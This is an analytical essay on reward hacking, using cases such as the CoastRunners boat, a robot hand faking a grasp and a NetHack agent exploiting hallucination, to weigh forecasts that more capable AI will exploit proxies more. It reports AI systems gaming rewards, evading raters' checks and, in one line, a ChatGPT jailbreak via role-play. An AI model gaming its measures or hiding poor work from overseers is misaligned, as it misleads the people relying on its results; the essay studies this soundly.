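# From optimization pressure to proxy exploitation: projecting AI failures forward from their cause

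## What is proxy exploitation, and how can it be projected forward?

Proxy exploitation occurs when an AI system improves on the measure it is trained on in ways that don't achieve what its designers wanted. The measure is called the *proxy*, and it might be a game score, the share of software tests a program passes, or a grade from another model. The proxy stands in for the *intended goal*, which is what the designers want. Most of the literature calls this behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming.

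OpenAI, an AI company, trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. People who play it try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But as OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, the agent stayed in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way up the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

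OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The agent has a *policy*, a rule that turns what is on the screen into an action. As it plays, the game returns a reward (here, points), and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The reward didn't depend on reaching the finish line, because the designers believed that points would track success in the race. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls a proxy misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. Here the designers wanted the agent to finish rather than circle, but the algorithm received only the score, which ranked circling higher.

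### Where the reward comes from

Language models have no built-in score like a game's, so developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to supply one. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the annotators' choice. It can then grade any number of answers that no person has read, though its grades are least reliable for answers unlike those in its training data. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour, retells how a team at OpenAI accidentally pushed a language model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model steered every story to a wedding party, probably because wedding scenes had pleased the annotators. This is called *overoptimization*, which means optimizing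 a proxy past the point where performance on the intended goal stops improving and begins to fall.

Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method, known as RLHF, in three steps: train a language model to follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then sample answers, score them and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. In the last step, developers usually maximize the average score minus a penalty proportional to the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. They need some such restraint because the reward signal is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective". It is still a proxy when people supply the feedback. In an early experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people compared short video clips of a robot hand that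 was meant to grasp objects. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers had to add visual cues for depth.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a *verifier*, a program or model that checks an output and supplies the reward. It may be a test suite, a checker for final answers or an AI judge with a list of criteria. Flattery doesn't affect a test suite, so many people think such rewards are safe from exploitation. Wang and colleagues object that the checks are narrow, since a verifier that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation. When the verifier is an AI judge, researchers can look directly for a gap between the reward and the intended goal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement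 Learning* (2026) describes training a model against one judge and then rescoring the same answers with a panel of three stronger judges, who all had to agree on each criterion. The prompts, criteria and weights stayed the same, so any difference in scores came from the judging. The panel is still only a better measure of the intended goal, which experiments in this field nearly always represent by some such "true" or "gold" reward.

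The slogan for all this is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

### Pressure, capability and the quality of the proxy

The slogan leaves open what has to increase before the measure fails, and people who cite it often conflate quantities that can vary separately.

*Optimization pressure* is how hard a process searches for high proxy scores. Developers can raise it without improving the model, by having the same model write a hundred answers instead of ten and keeping the one with the highest score, training for more steps, or allowing a wider range of actions. *Capability* is how well a system performs tasks in general. Swapping in a better model raises it, even if the number of samples and training steps stays the same. *Proxy quality* is how closely the measure follows the intended goal. OpenAI could have improved it by rearranging the targets,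 without changing the agent. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably would not have circled endlessly on a slightly different layout or a course with no lagoon.

Proxy quality depends on the other two in one respect. A score can match how well boats race perfectly when they are only skilled enough to follow the course, but match it badly once they can hold a timed circle. So a proxy can get worse without anyone changing it, because new behaviour has become possible.

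*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and lists stronger optimization and more capable models as two things that can widen the gap between proxy and intended reward. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two less carefully. They offer their hypothesis as an explanation of why reward hacking gets worse "as models get smarter", but the forces in it are the information lost when a rich goal is reduced to a simple score, the search pressure from training, and the mutual adaptation of policy and evaluator. Extending the hypothesis to smarter models requires the further assumption that a more capable model under the same training searches the proxy more effectively.

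That is plausible, but it is unlikely to be the only effect. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, points out that a more capable language model might also generalize better from its feedback, and so behave more as its designers intended. A Minecraft agent in Dharna and colleagues' collection shows how competence can work against an exploit. OpenAI researchers rewarded the agent for obtaining items, but a glitch could make an item appear in its inventory, and trigger the reward, without the agent having made it. These phantom items were useless for building anything else. An agent first trained on a broad set of videos of human play got stuck collecting them. One first trained on just the opening minutes of human games did not, and the researchers guessed that it had learned basic crafting better. An agent that makes real tools can go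 on to earn larger rewards than the glitch provides.

### Two forecasts from one boat

There are two ways to get from the boat to a prediction about future systems.

*Surface induction* is the inference that the next trained system will exploit its proxy because many earlier ones have. The boat and the robot hand both did. So did an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) had already gathered around 60 examples. The inference needs no theory of why these failures happened, but the record is weaker evidence than its length suggests. It can't supply a failure rate because it leaves out the systems that did what their designers wanted.

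*Mechanism-based extrapolation* predicts failures from their cause. Somewhere on the map, the boat could score higher than it would by racing. The search covered enough possible behaviour to find that place, so training settled there. A stronger search covers more behaviour and will find more such places, including ones that a weaker search missed. Krakovna and colleagues argued early on that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm that can't find it ends up closer to what the designer wanted. Dung applies this to the boat and suggests that an inferior agent might simply have raced. This is a conjecture, since OpenAI's post describes no weaker agent for comparison. The premise that score and goal diverge somewhere has better support, because *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that a proxy must meet a very strong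 condition to be immune to exploitation.

The two forecasts agree for the boat as OpenAI trained it, but they differ once someone fixes the game. Suppose the targets no longer reappear, and a hundred newly trained boats all race properly. A forecaster who counts runs of the fixed game expects the next boat to race properly too. A forecaster who reasons from the cause asks whether the fix removed every way to score well without racing properly, or only the one that this search had found. If it removed only that one, the same training may well keep producing boats that race properly while a stronger search finds another exploit.

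Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiding team first won by picking up a wall and running away with it forever, because the playground had no edge. The researchers added boundaries. With further training, the seekers began standing on boxes and "surfing" them to the hiders' shelters, and the hiders forced ramps out through the new walls. Both tactics used quirks in the physics simulator that the researchers had not meant to be part of the game.

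The case most relevant to search strength comes from NetHack, a dungeon game. One benchmark task asks an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. A new method achieved an unprecedented 40 percent success rate, but its developers found that the agent was staying on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold. Eating the mold causes hallucinations that make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the success check passed. Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had never found this exploit, so anyone counting cases beforehand would have judged the check sound. The developers suspected that their method found it because it searched more powerfully and so reached rarer parts of the game. However, this is their interpretation of a single case, and they did not test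 it by varying search strength alone.

The forecasts can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the course has no lagoon, or if honest play earns more than any exploit within reach (as it seems to have done for the second Minecraft agent), the mechanism gives no reason to expect exploitation, however many other systems have shown it. Surface induction from those systems would still predict exploitation, because it has no grounds for making an exception.

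### Ability, rate and harm

"More exploitation" can mean that a system is better able to find an exploit and carry it out (*ability*), that it does so more often under given conditions (*rate*), or that more harm follows when it does (*harm*). Experiments that seem to contradict each other have sometimes measured different things. The mechanism as stated for the boat applies most directly to ability. Predicting the rate from it also requires knowing what the system's training rewarded and what else the system could have done for the same points.

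In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on a text version of Boat Race, a small grid game that rewards stepping on arrow tiles to encourage players to complete laps. The prompts did not mention the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile, and continued after noting in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, and averaged 48.4 on the hidden measure of intended performance, compared with 12.7 for GPT-5-mini.

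The result doesn't show that the Qwen model was unable to exploit, since stepping back and forth is easier than driving a lap. It doesn't show restraint either, because the laps also earned more of the *visible* reward, 24.1 against 9.4, so a system maximizing only that reward would have driven them too. The result leaves open how either model would behave in a game where stepping back and forth earned more reward. Rates of exploitation also vary with small changes in conditions. When Çağatan and Zhao told a sibling model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Good scores can also be accidental. In another game, which tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well because it mistook the off-switch for an item to collect and walked into it.

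The harm from proxy exploitation depends mostly on what people use the score for. OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing", which it was in a video game. *Rogue AIs*, part of an overview of catastrophic AI risks, also discusses hospital software that used patients' past healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software picked out fewer than half of the Black patients who should have received extra care. The harm came from hospitals using a poor proxy to decide who got treatment, and involved no ingenious search. *Rogue AIs* predicts that the danger will grow as people give AI systems more power to act, which can happen even if the systems don't get better at exploiting their measures or do so more often.

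## When does a known cause support a forecast better than past cases do?

The hundred boats that all raced properly in the repaired game are good evidence about the next one. If training produced an exploiting boat 3 percent of the time, the chance of getting a hundred proper racers in a row would be less than 5 percent, so a forecaster can be fairly sure that the rate is lower. This calculation doesn't require a theory of why boats exploit, but it does assume that the next boat comes from the same process as the other hundred, which isn't the case if the search is stronger.

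David Hume made the general point in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Bread has nourished him before, but to infer that it will nourish him again, he has to assume that the future will resemble the past. Experience can't establish that assumption, because every argument from experience already relies on it. Hume didn't conclude that people should stop expecting bread to nourish them, but he noticed that they rely on some resemblances and not others. Eggs look as alike as anything does, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same.

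Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, treated this selectiveness as a separate problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we only count past cases, the same stones therefore support two forecasts about emeralds first examined after the date: that they will be green, and that they will be blue. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if its past instances give a reason to expect it in new cases. "Green" is projectible and "grue" isn't, but the list of examined emeralds doesn't show which is which. Goodman proposed preferring the predicates that people have habitually used to make predictions, which is little help with a new kind of thing, because nobody has formed those habits yet.

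Catalogues of AI failures raise the same difficulty without any invented words. Every exploit in them raised a score, and somebody noticed every one. A forecaster who projects both features will predict that future systems will exploit their proxies and that people will always catch them. The first prediction may be right, but the catalogue can't support the second, because an exploit that nobody noticed could never have been listed. To see the difference, the forecaster has to know how the catalogue was compiled, and the entries don't include that information.

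A forecaster who takes a frequency from past cases must also choose which cases to count. For example, a new model that a company is training to write software, with a test suite as the verifier, could be grouped with game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, with language models of all kinds, or with commercial products that a company checks before release. These groups have different failure rates, so the forecast depends on which one the forecaster chooses. Philosophers call the chosen group the *reference class*. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but that class may be empty for a system that is new in the respect that matters. Knowing the cause helps because it lets a forecaster tell which differences between cases affect the outcome.

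### Extrapolating across a change in causes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made this into a rule for forecasting in two 2008 blog posts. *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* argues against inferring that things alike in one way will be alike in another. A computer chip adds because its maker understood addition well enough to show that the transistors would perform it, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. The chip would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus.

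His main example is less convincing now than when he wrote it. He mocked the idea that a network of artificial neurons would be intelligent because brains have neurons too, pointing out that earthworms also have them. All the leading language models now run on such networks. He was still right that the resemblance was a poor reason to expect success. But a bad argument for a conclusion isn't evidence against it, and anyone who concluded from the weakness of the analogy that the networks wouldn't work was wrong.

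The second post, Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* (2008), is more careful about when each kind of reasoning applies. Yudkowsky grants that engineers can plot the path of the first moon rocket before its launch, because they can predict each part of the problem precisely. For familiar kinds of project, where people are habitually too optimistic, he recommends the *outside view*, which means assuming that a project will go about as well as similar ones did and ignoring reasons why it might be special. He thinks both methods fail when something is new and the underlying causes have changed, because there is too little precision for a calculation and people end up arguing about which past cases are similar. In that situation, he thinks we can only picture the causal process and draw loose, qualitative conclusions when the considerations point heavily one way.

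Yudkowsky is suspicious of forecasts that extend an observed regularity past a change in whatever was producing it. He puts the regularity at level N and its causes at level N − 1. His example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Writing in 2008, he accepted extending the curve to 2015 but objected to extending it past the arrival of superhuman AI, because the pace of the doubling depended on human engineers thinking at human speed. He was confident that progress would speed up if minds a million times faster took over the engineering, but he declined to say by how much or whether it would still be exponential.

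The clean record of the hundred boats is a level N fact in this sense, and the strength of the search is one of its level N − 1 causes.

Yudkowsky was arguing with the economist Robin Hanson, who had extrapolated a much longer series. By Hanson's count, animal brains, humans, farming and industry had each begun a new and faster mode of growth, and the spacing of these transitions suggested that another might be due. Yudkowsky asked why the transitions had happened, whether the same causes were still at work, and how surprised Hanson would be if the series stopped. Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as it had. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't think of a historical case in which reasoning from causes had clashed with the outside view, so he had no track record to offer for his own method.

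The next day, Hanson (2008) rejected the contrast between deep and surface features altogether in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, using the example of a hammer. Working out how hard it hits requires knowing its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil, while judging whether it would look good on a wall requires knowing its texture and colour. A mask with the same texture and colour is therefore only superficially like the hammer to someone packing a toolbox, but like it in every way that matters to someone decorating a room. Hanson argued that every comparison leaves out some details, and that a good one keeps those that matter for its purpose. He thought that the economics of growth kept the right details for forecasting machine intelligence, and that Yudkowsky's notion of optimization had not yet been shown to work on a range of cases.

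Hanson is right that no feature is deep in itself, and Yudkowsky had nearly conceded this when he wrote that what counts as deep depends on the change one is trying to extrapolate past. But Hanson's criterion is incomplete, because people disagree about which details matter. When the purpose is to forecast what happens after something changes, the relevant features are the causes of the outcome, meaning those that would alter it if somebody altered them. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, but this doesn't settle which causal story to believe, and Hanson's complaint about unproven abstractions still applies to that choice.

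### Asking for predictions in advance

The AI researcher Richard Ngo took up that complaint with Yudkowsky in a written conversation in 2021. He asked for successful predictions made with expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely each action is to bring them about. Yudkowsky relies on this theory when he argues that very capable AI systems will be dangerous. Ngo reasoned that a deep theory ought to have many applications, including some nobody had anticipated. Probability theory had such applications, for example through the central limit theorem, which describes how averages of many random quantities behave. He said it would be strange for a theory to support such strong claims about things no one can yet check and be no help with things people can check.

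Yudkowsky answered that the successes of such a theory don't look like predictions, because people already expected them from common sense. Evolutionary psychology implies that people will enjoy sex, and nobody gives it credit for that, although creatures without an evolutionary history might just as easily have enjoyed rolling down hills. In another of his examples, which comes close to proxy exploitation, someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making it. He also pointed out that there are only two big examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings. Someone who refuses to theorize from them will still make predictions, using theories they haven't stated.

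Ngo was not persuaded. He argued that people have often overestimated how strongly the data favour an elegant theory, and he knew of almost no reliable protection against this except falsifiable predictions. Having only two examples made the lack of such predictions a bigger problem. Yudkowsky replied that he had already lowered his confidence to allow for this, whereas he would simply call a perpetual motion machine impossible.

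Ngo's argument is the stronger one for outsiders. A theory's proponent may see that the old facts follow strictly from it, but everyone else has trouble distinguishing that from a story flexible enough to fit any outcome. The easiest way to tell is to make a forecast beforehand. A shortage of examples may excuse expected utility theory from doing this, but it doesn't excuse forecasts about proxy exploitation, because researchers can train as many boat-racing agents as they like, vary the strength of the search, and write down their predictions first.

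Earlier in the same conversation, Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed how a forecast can be wrong even if each step of its causal reasoning is right. Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson had centred on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system uses each gain in capability to improve itself further. He had missed that AI could also advance rapidly simply because developers put far more computing power into training. He maintained that his argument had been sound about its own subject and that other things had happened first. Ngo replied that a forecast also assumes, usually without saying so, that nothing else will get in the way. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such assumptions explicitly.

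### From rats to people

Toxicologists face a more developed version of this problem, because they test chemicals on animals to learn how the chemicals affect people. The philosopher Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is about it. By extrapolation he means applying a causal claim about one population, the *model*, to another, the *target*, without being able to assume that the two are alike. According to *Models and mechanisms*, any account of extrapolation must explain how researchers can extrapolate even though model and target differ in ways that affect the outcome, and how they can tell that a model is suitable when they know little about the target.

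Steel calls the second difficulty the *extrapolator's circle*. To show that rats are a good guide to whether a chemical causes cancer in humans, a researcher seems to need to know how the chemical acts in humans. But if the researcher already knew that, the rat study would be unnecessary.

Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. The researcher first works out the mechanism in the animal, then compares the animal and the human only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. The book's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on peanuts and maize. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but adult mice resist it, so the results in these two species don't settle whether it causes cancer in humans. The mechanism is more informative. Enzymes in the liver turn aflatoxin into a reactive compound that damages DNA, and other enzymes can neutralize the compound before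 it does so. Mice are unusually good at neutralizing it, so researchers compare that step, which they can examine in samples of human liver without feeding anyone aflatoxin. Human liver is much less good at it than mouse liver. Steel concludes that the rat is the better guide, although Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of the book, notes that rats and humans also metabolize the poison differently in ways that researchers must take into account. The contrast with mice is also imperfect, since infant mice do develop liver tumours from aflatoxin.

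The method avoids the circle because it requires only partial knowledge of the target. Steel adds that if an early difference can affect the outcome only through a later stage, it is enough to compare the later stage. For example, a researcher who finds the same kind of DNA damage in rats and humans doesn't need to check every reaction that led to it.

A successful comparison supports a fairly modest conclusion, which Steel states as a theorem and Russo summarizes. Suppose aflatoxin raises the rate of cancer in rats, and the routes by which the poison affects the disease all act in the same direction. Then it also raises the rate in humans, provided the mechanism works without disruption in at least some of them. (A disrupting factor is one that blocks every route.) The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, since it would hold even if the mechanism were intact in one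 person in a thousand. Yudkowsky had reached much the same limit when he restricted himself to qualitative conclusions.

Even a claim about direction can be read in two ways, which Steel calls *comparative* and *monotonic*. On the comparative reading, any dose within some range gives a higher rate of cancer than no dose. On the monotonic reading, which is much stronger, each increase in the dose raises the rate further. An experiment that compares a weak search with a strong one could show that the strong one exploits more, but not that every further increase in strength leads to more exploitation, because exploitation could peak somewhere in between or level off.

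The method carries over to AI only partly. Here the model is the set of existing systems and the target is a system that nobody has built, so there is no equivalent of the liver sample. Developers can still inspect the early stages of the process. They can examine the test suite they plan to use, look for ways to pass it without doing the work, and decide how much search to apply. They can't examine the late stage, which is what the trained system will then do, and that stage is the most likely to differ. Steel's shortcut therefore doesn't work here, because it depends on observing the late stage. The best available substitute is a series of existing systems of increasing strength, since developers can observe the late stage in each one.

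According to the Lucas critique in economics, a statistical model of an economy may forecast well for a while but still fail to predict the effect of a new policy, because people change how they make decisions in response to it. Steel calls such policies *structure-altering* because they change the mechanism itself. Removing an exploit and then continuing to train is also a structure-altering intervention. The agent learns again under the new rules, as the hide-and-seek players did once they had walls around them, so its behaviour under the old rules is a poor guide to what it will do next.

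Russo accepts most of Steel's account but thinks it is missing a step. Different mechanisms can produce the same statistics, so correctly inferring that a cause works in the target doesn't show that it works there in the same way. She also points out that doctors usually extend the results of drug trials to other patients without considering mechanisms. That seems reasonable when the new patients closely resemble the old ones, as the hundred-and-first boat resembles the first hundred.

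### A mechanism that misled

A plausible mechanism can also be worse than no mechanism, as cardiologists learned from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who survive a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. It seemed reasonable to think that the extra beats triggered the fatal rhythms, and that suppressing the beats with drugs would save lives. Encainide and flecainide suppressed them very well, and doctors were already prescribing such drugs for this purpose.

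The trial gave the theory every chance. Before assigning anyone to a group, the investigators tried the drugs on each patient, and they randomized only those whose irregular beats a drug had suppressed. These patients then received either that drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported on 1,498 people after an average of ten months:

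| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3 percent of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5 percent of those on placebo. The excess was largest for deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

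The irregular beats were a proxy in the sense used for AI systems. Doctors could measure them, they went along with the risk of death, and treatment improved the measure while making the outcome worse. Experiments had shown that the drugs suppressed the beats, but the claim that the beats caused the deaths was inferred from the two occurring together, and both may simply be signs of a damaged heart. The argument also left out the drugs' other effects. Echt and colleagues said the reason for the extra deaths was unknown. Cardiologists have since mostly blamed the way these drugs slow electrical signals through the heart, which in tissue short of blood can let a signal circle back and keep a dangerous rhythm going. In Steel's terms, the routes from drug to death had opposing effects, so his theorem wouldn't have applied.

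Ordinary clinical experience would have been no better at revealing the harm. At these rates, a doctor with twenty such patients would expect one or two deaths over ten months with the drugs and perhaps one without them. That difference is too small for one doctor to notice, so it took a randomized comparison to show it.

What happened next supports forecasting from past cases. The investigators then tested a third drug, moricizine, for which the early results had not shown the same harm. Someone who looked only at the fact that both earlier drugs had killed patients would have expected moricizine to do so too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not receive it, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial as well.

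### Four tests

Knowledge of mechanisms also comes from past cases. Pharmacologists believe that flecainide slows the heart's electrical signals because it has done so whenever they measured it, and Hume's objection to induction applies to that belief too. Reasoning from a cause still means generalizing from experience, but at a lower level, where cases are often more numerous and varied and experimenters can change one thing at a time. It therefore differs from counting outcomes only in degree. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, which examines research on heart disease and statins, treats plain counting as one of four strategies for extrapolating from animals to humans, and argues that a strategy is more reliable the more directly it establishes that their mechanisms are similar.

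A forecast that rests on a mechanism, such as Dung's argument from current AI failures to future ones, therefore deserves more confidence the more of these tests it passes:

1. *Someone has shown the cause by intervention.* Changing it, while everything else stays the same, changes the outcome. The link between irregular beats and deaths failed this test. So does the NetHack developers' suggestion that a more powerful search found the yellow mold exploit, because they never varied the search alone.
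2. *The cause operates in the target.* For a system that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster should at least be able to name the stage at which it is likeliest to differ from present systems, and have some evidence about that stage.
3. *The forecast accounts for counteracting causes.* A stronger search finds more exploits, but it may also find honest strategies that earn more, and developers repair the flaws they notice. If nobody knows which effect is larger, the mechanism doesn't settle even the direction.
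4. *The mechanism has made correct predictions in advance.* They should concern conditions that nobody had examined when the forecaster made them. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale when they fitted a curve to moderate amounts of search against a reward model and then checked it against much larger amounts.

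## How does the argument run, premise by premise?

Dung, a philosopher, asks what present AI failures imply about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). By AGI he means a system that outperforms people in some strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion or hacking, and is reasonably competent in many others. He concludes that if anyone builds AGI in the next few decades, getting it to pursue its designers' goals might be very difficult. He argues for this partly by generalizing from two present systems and partly by reasoning from the cause of their failures. He doesn't separate these two arguments, but it helps to do so because either could fail without the other.

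### What the two cases show

The cases are the CoastRunners boat and ChatGPT from January 2023. OpenAI had used RLHF partly to stop ChatGPT from stating falsehoods and producing offensive or dangerous text. It still insisted that 47 is larger than 64, and users could get instructions for a Molotov cocktail by drawing it into a game of pretend. Dung calls both systems *misaligned*, meaning that they didn't pursue the goals their designers wanted, not that they pursued those goals badly. In his usage, a system has a goal if assuming it has one helps people predict what it does, so the boat had the goal of a high score whether or not it had anything like a desire.

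He draws five lessons. Misalignment is hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect. It is hard to fix, even for a company with strong commercial reasons to try. It doesn't depend on one training method, since GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text, had the same faults as ChatGPT. It makes systems less useful. And it is the default outcome of machine learning, in the sense that designers avoid it only after much trial and error, if at all.

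The last lesson is the weakest, because two systems picked for misbehaving can't supply a failure rate, and neither can a catalogue of failures. Dung admits that his method isn't exhaustive, and he relies on the general experience that designers' first attempts at a reward are often wrong. All five lessons are also observations about systems from 2023 or earlier. They don't show whether misalignment gets better or worse as systems improve, and to work that out he needs to identify its cause.

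### The causal argument

Dung gives the causal argument in a few paragraphs on risks that grow with capability. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. The proxy is imperfect. The reward used in training doesn't match the intended goal exactly.
2. Some available behaviour scores higher on the proxy while serving the goal worse.
3. More capable systems are likelier to find such behaviour.
4. When they find it, they will produce it.
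5. Designers don't correct the proxy as fast as systems get better at exploiting it.

It follows that more capable systems will exploit their proxies more.

He argues for premise 1 on the grounds that designers use proxies because what they want is hard to specify and measure. An army, for example, wants to win a war, but it may also want to spare civilians, respect human rights, lose few of its own soldiers and avoid wrecking the environment, and nobody has quantified the right balance. He restricts the point to reinforcement learning and says in a footnote that it doesn't carry over straightforwardly to systems trained in other ways.

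Dung illustrates premise 2 with the boat but doesn't argue for it. The premise moves from a reward that "only imperfectly correlates" with the goal to behaviour that strongly deviates from that goal, but the first doesn't guarantee the second. A driving test that confuses which of two crashes is worse is an imperfect measure, yet someone who gets the highest possible mark on it still drives well. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that almost any imperfect proxy will rank some pair of behaviours the wrong way round, but that pair could be two kinds of crash. The argument requires an error near the top of the proxy's ranking, where a strong optimizer will end up.

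To support premise 3, he points out that trained agents already find exploits that people hadn't thought of, and infers that agents better than us in important domains will find more. This premise is the most plausible of the five, at least when the proxy stays the same while the system improves.

Premise 4 is unstated, and premise 5 is mostly unstated. Dung argues that correction is hard and will get harder when people can no longer judge a system's work. If a language model wrote scientific papers beyond its readers' understanding, they would struggle to tell whether it was advancing science or making things up. But premise 5 compares two speeds, and correction can still keep up as it gets harder if more people work on it or they have better tools.

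### Finding an exploit and using it

How much defense premise 4 needs depends on what finding an exploit involves. During training, an agent finds an exploit by stumbling on it, and the reward then reinforces it. The boat couldn't have found the lagoon without going there. In such cases, finding an exploit and using it are almost the same event, so premise 4 needs almost no defense.

But a language model can also find an exploit by reading. While fixing a program, it may notice that it could edit the tests, yet not edit them. Here premise 4 is a substantial claim about what the model is trying to do. Dung's wording does not distinguish finding an exploit from trying to use it. He writes that a system could find ways of maximizing its reward "upon deployment", but training has usually ended by then, so there is no reward left to maximize. His sentence makes sense only if the trained system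 still pursues reward, or something close to it, as a goal of its own. He does say that the reward function determines a reinforcement learning agent's goals, but that comes from his account of what a goal is, and he offers no evidence that trained systems behave that way in new conditions.

The same gap weakens his boldest claim. For a superintelligent system that greatly exceeds human abilities, Dung expects that "every possible way to reward hack will actually be found". Taken literally, this is false. Suppose a bug makes a test suite pass any program that contains one particular string of 256 random bits. A system that can't read the suite's code could only guess the string, however intelligent it was, and a trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have given it less than one chance in 10^47 of finding it. The claim is more reasonable if limited to exploits that a system could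 work out from what it can observe.

Even then, the claim is about which strategies a system finds. A system that had found every exploit would presumably have found every honest strategy too. If it optimized only the proxy, it would choose whichever strategy scored highest, and more capability would make no further difference. If circling the lagoon is the highest-scoring behaviour in CoastRunners, the perfect boat circles, but in Çağatan and Zhao's grid game, where laps earned more visible reward, the perfect agent may well drive laps. At this limit, the forecast of exploitation therefore depends entirely on a strong form of premise 2, in which an exploit outscores every honest strategy the system could carry out.

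### What Dung concedes

Dung makes two concessions that deserve more room than he gives them. One is that misaligned systems tend to be less useful, which gives people a reason not to deploy them. He doubts this reason will outweigh the commercial and military incentives to use AGI. It also deters only people who notice the loss of usefulness, and many exploits, like the robot hand's, work by making poor output look good.

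The other is his point that more capable models may generalize better from feedback. ChatGPT's raters would have marked down the claim about 47 and 64, so that mistake was a failure to earn reward, and a better learner would make fewer like it. But where the raters are wrong, a better learner will reproduce their errors more closely.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose raters judge 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 950 right. A weak model gives the raters' preferred answer 70 percent of the time, and a strong model gives it 98 percent of the time. These rates are the same for the questions the raters got right and the ones they got wrong.

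| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 680 | 932 |
| Errors that raters would catch | 285 | 19 |
| Errors that raters reward | 35 | 49 |

The strong model benefits from its raters' mistakes more often than the weak model does, as Dung fears, but it is also far more truthful, as he concedes. Which model is safer depends on how harmful their errors are. If all errors are equally bad, the strong model is clearly safer. But nobody checking its work would spot 49 of its 68 errors, compared with 35 of the weak model's 320, which fits Dung's claim that misalignment gets harder to detect.

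### A version with learned goals

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) defend a similar conclusion but focus mainly on the premises that Dung supports least. They assume that developers will build AGI roughly as they build language models, by training a network to predict large amounts of data and then training it with RLHF on a wide range of computer tasks.

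They assume that, other things being equal, training favours the goals that have most consistently gone along with reward. They don't take for granted that the trained system will pursue reward itself. The intended goal may be among those favoured, but they describe three ways a system could learn others. If raters regularly reward convincing falsehoods, it may learn the goal of convincing people. It may become fixed on the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number a supervisor records. Or it may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied success, such as acquiring resources, if many of its training tasks involved that.

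They give a small example of the third. Researchers rewarded an agent for opening boxes in a game where each box needed a key and keys were scarce. When they tested it with more keys than boxes, it still collected keys competently, though it had no use for most of them. The reward in this game was correct, so failures of this sort don't depend on premise 1. A more accurate proxy wouldn't have prevented this one, although training with plentiful keys might have.

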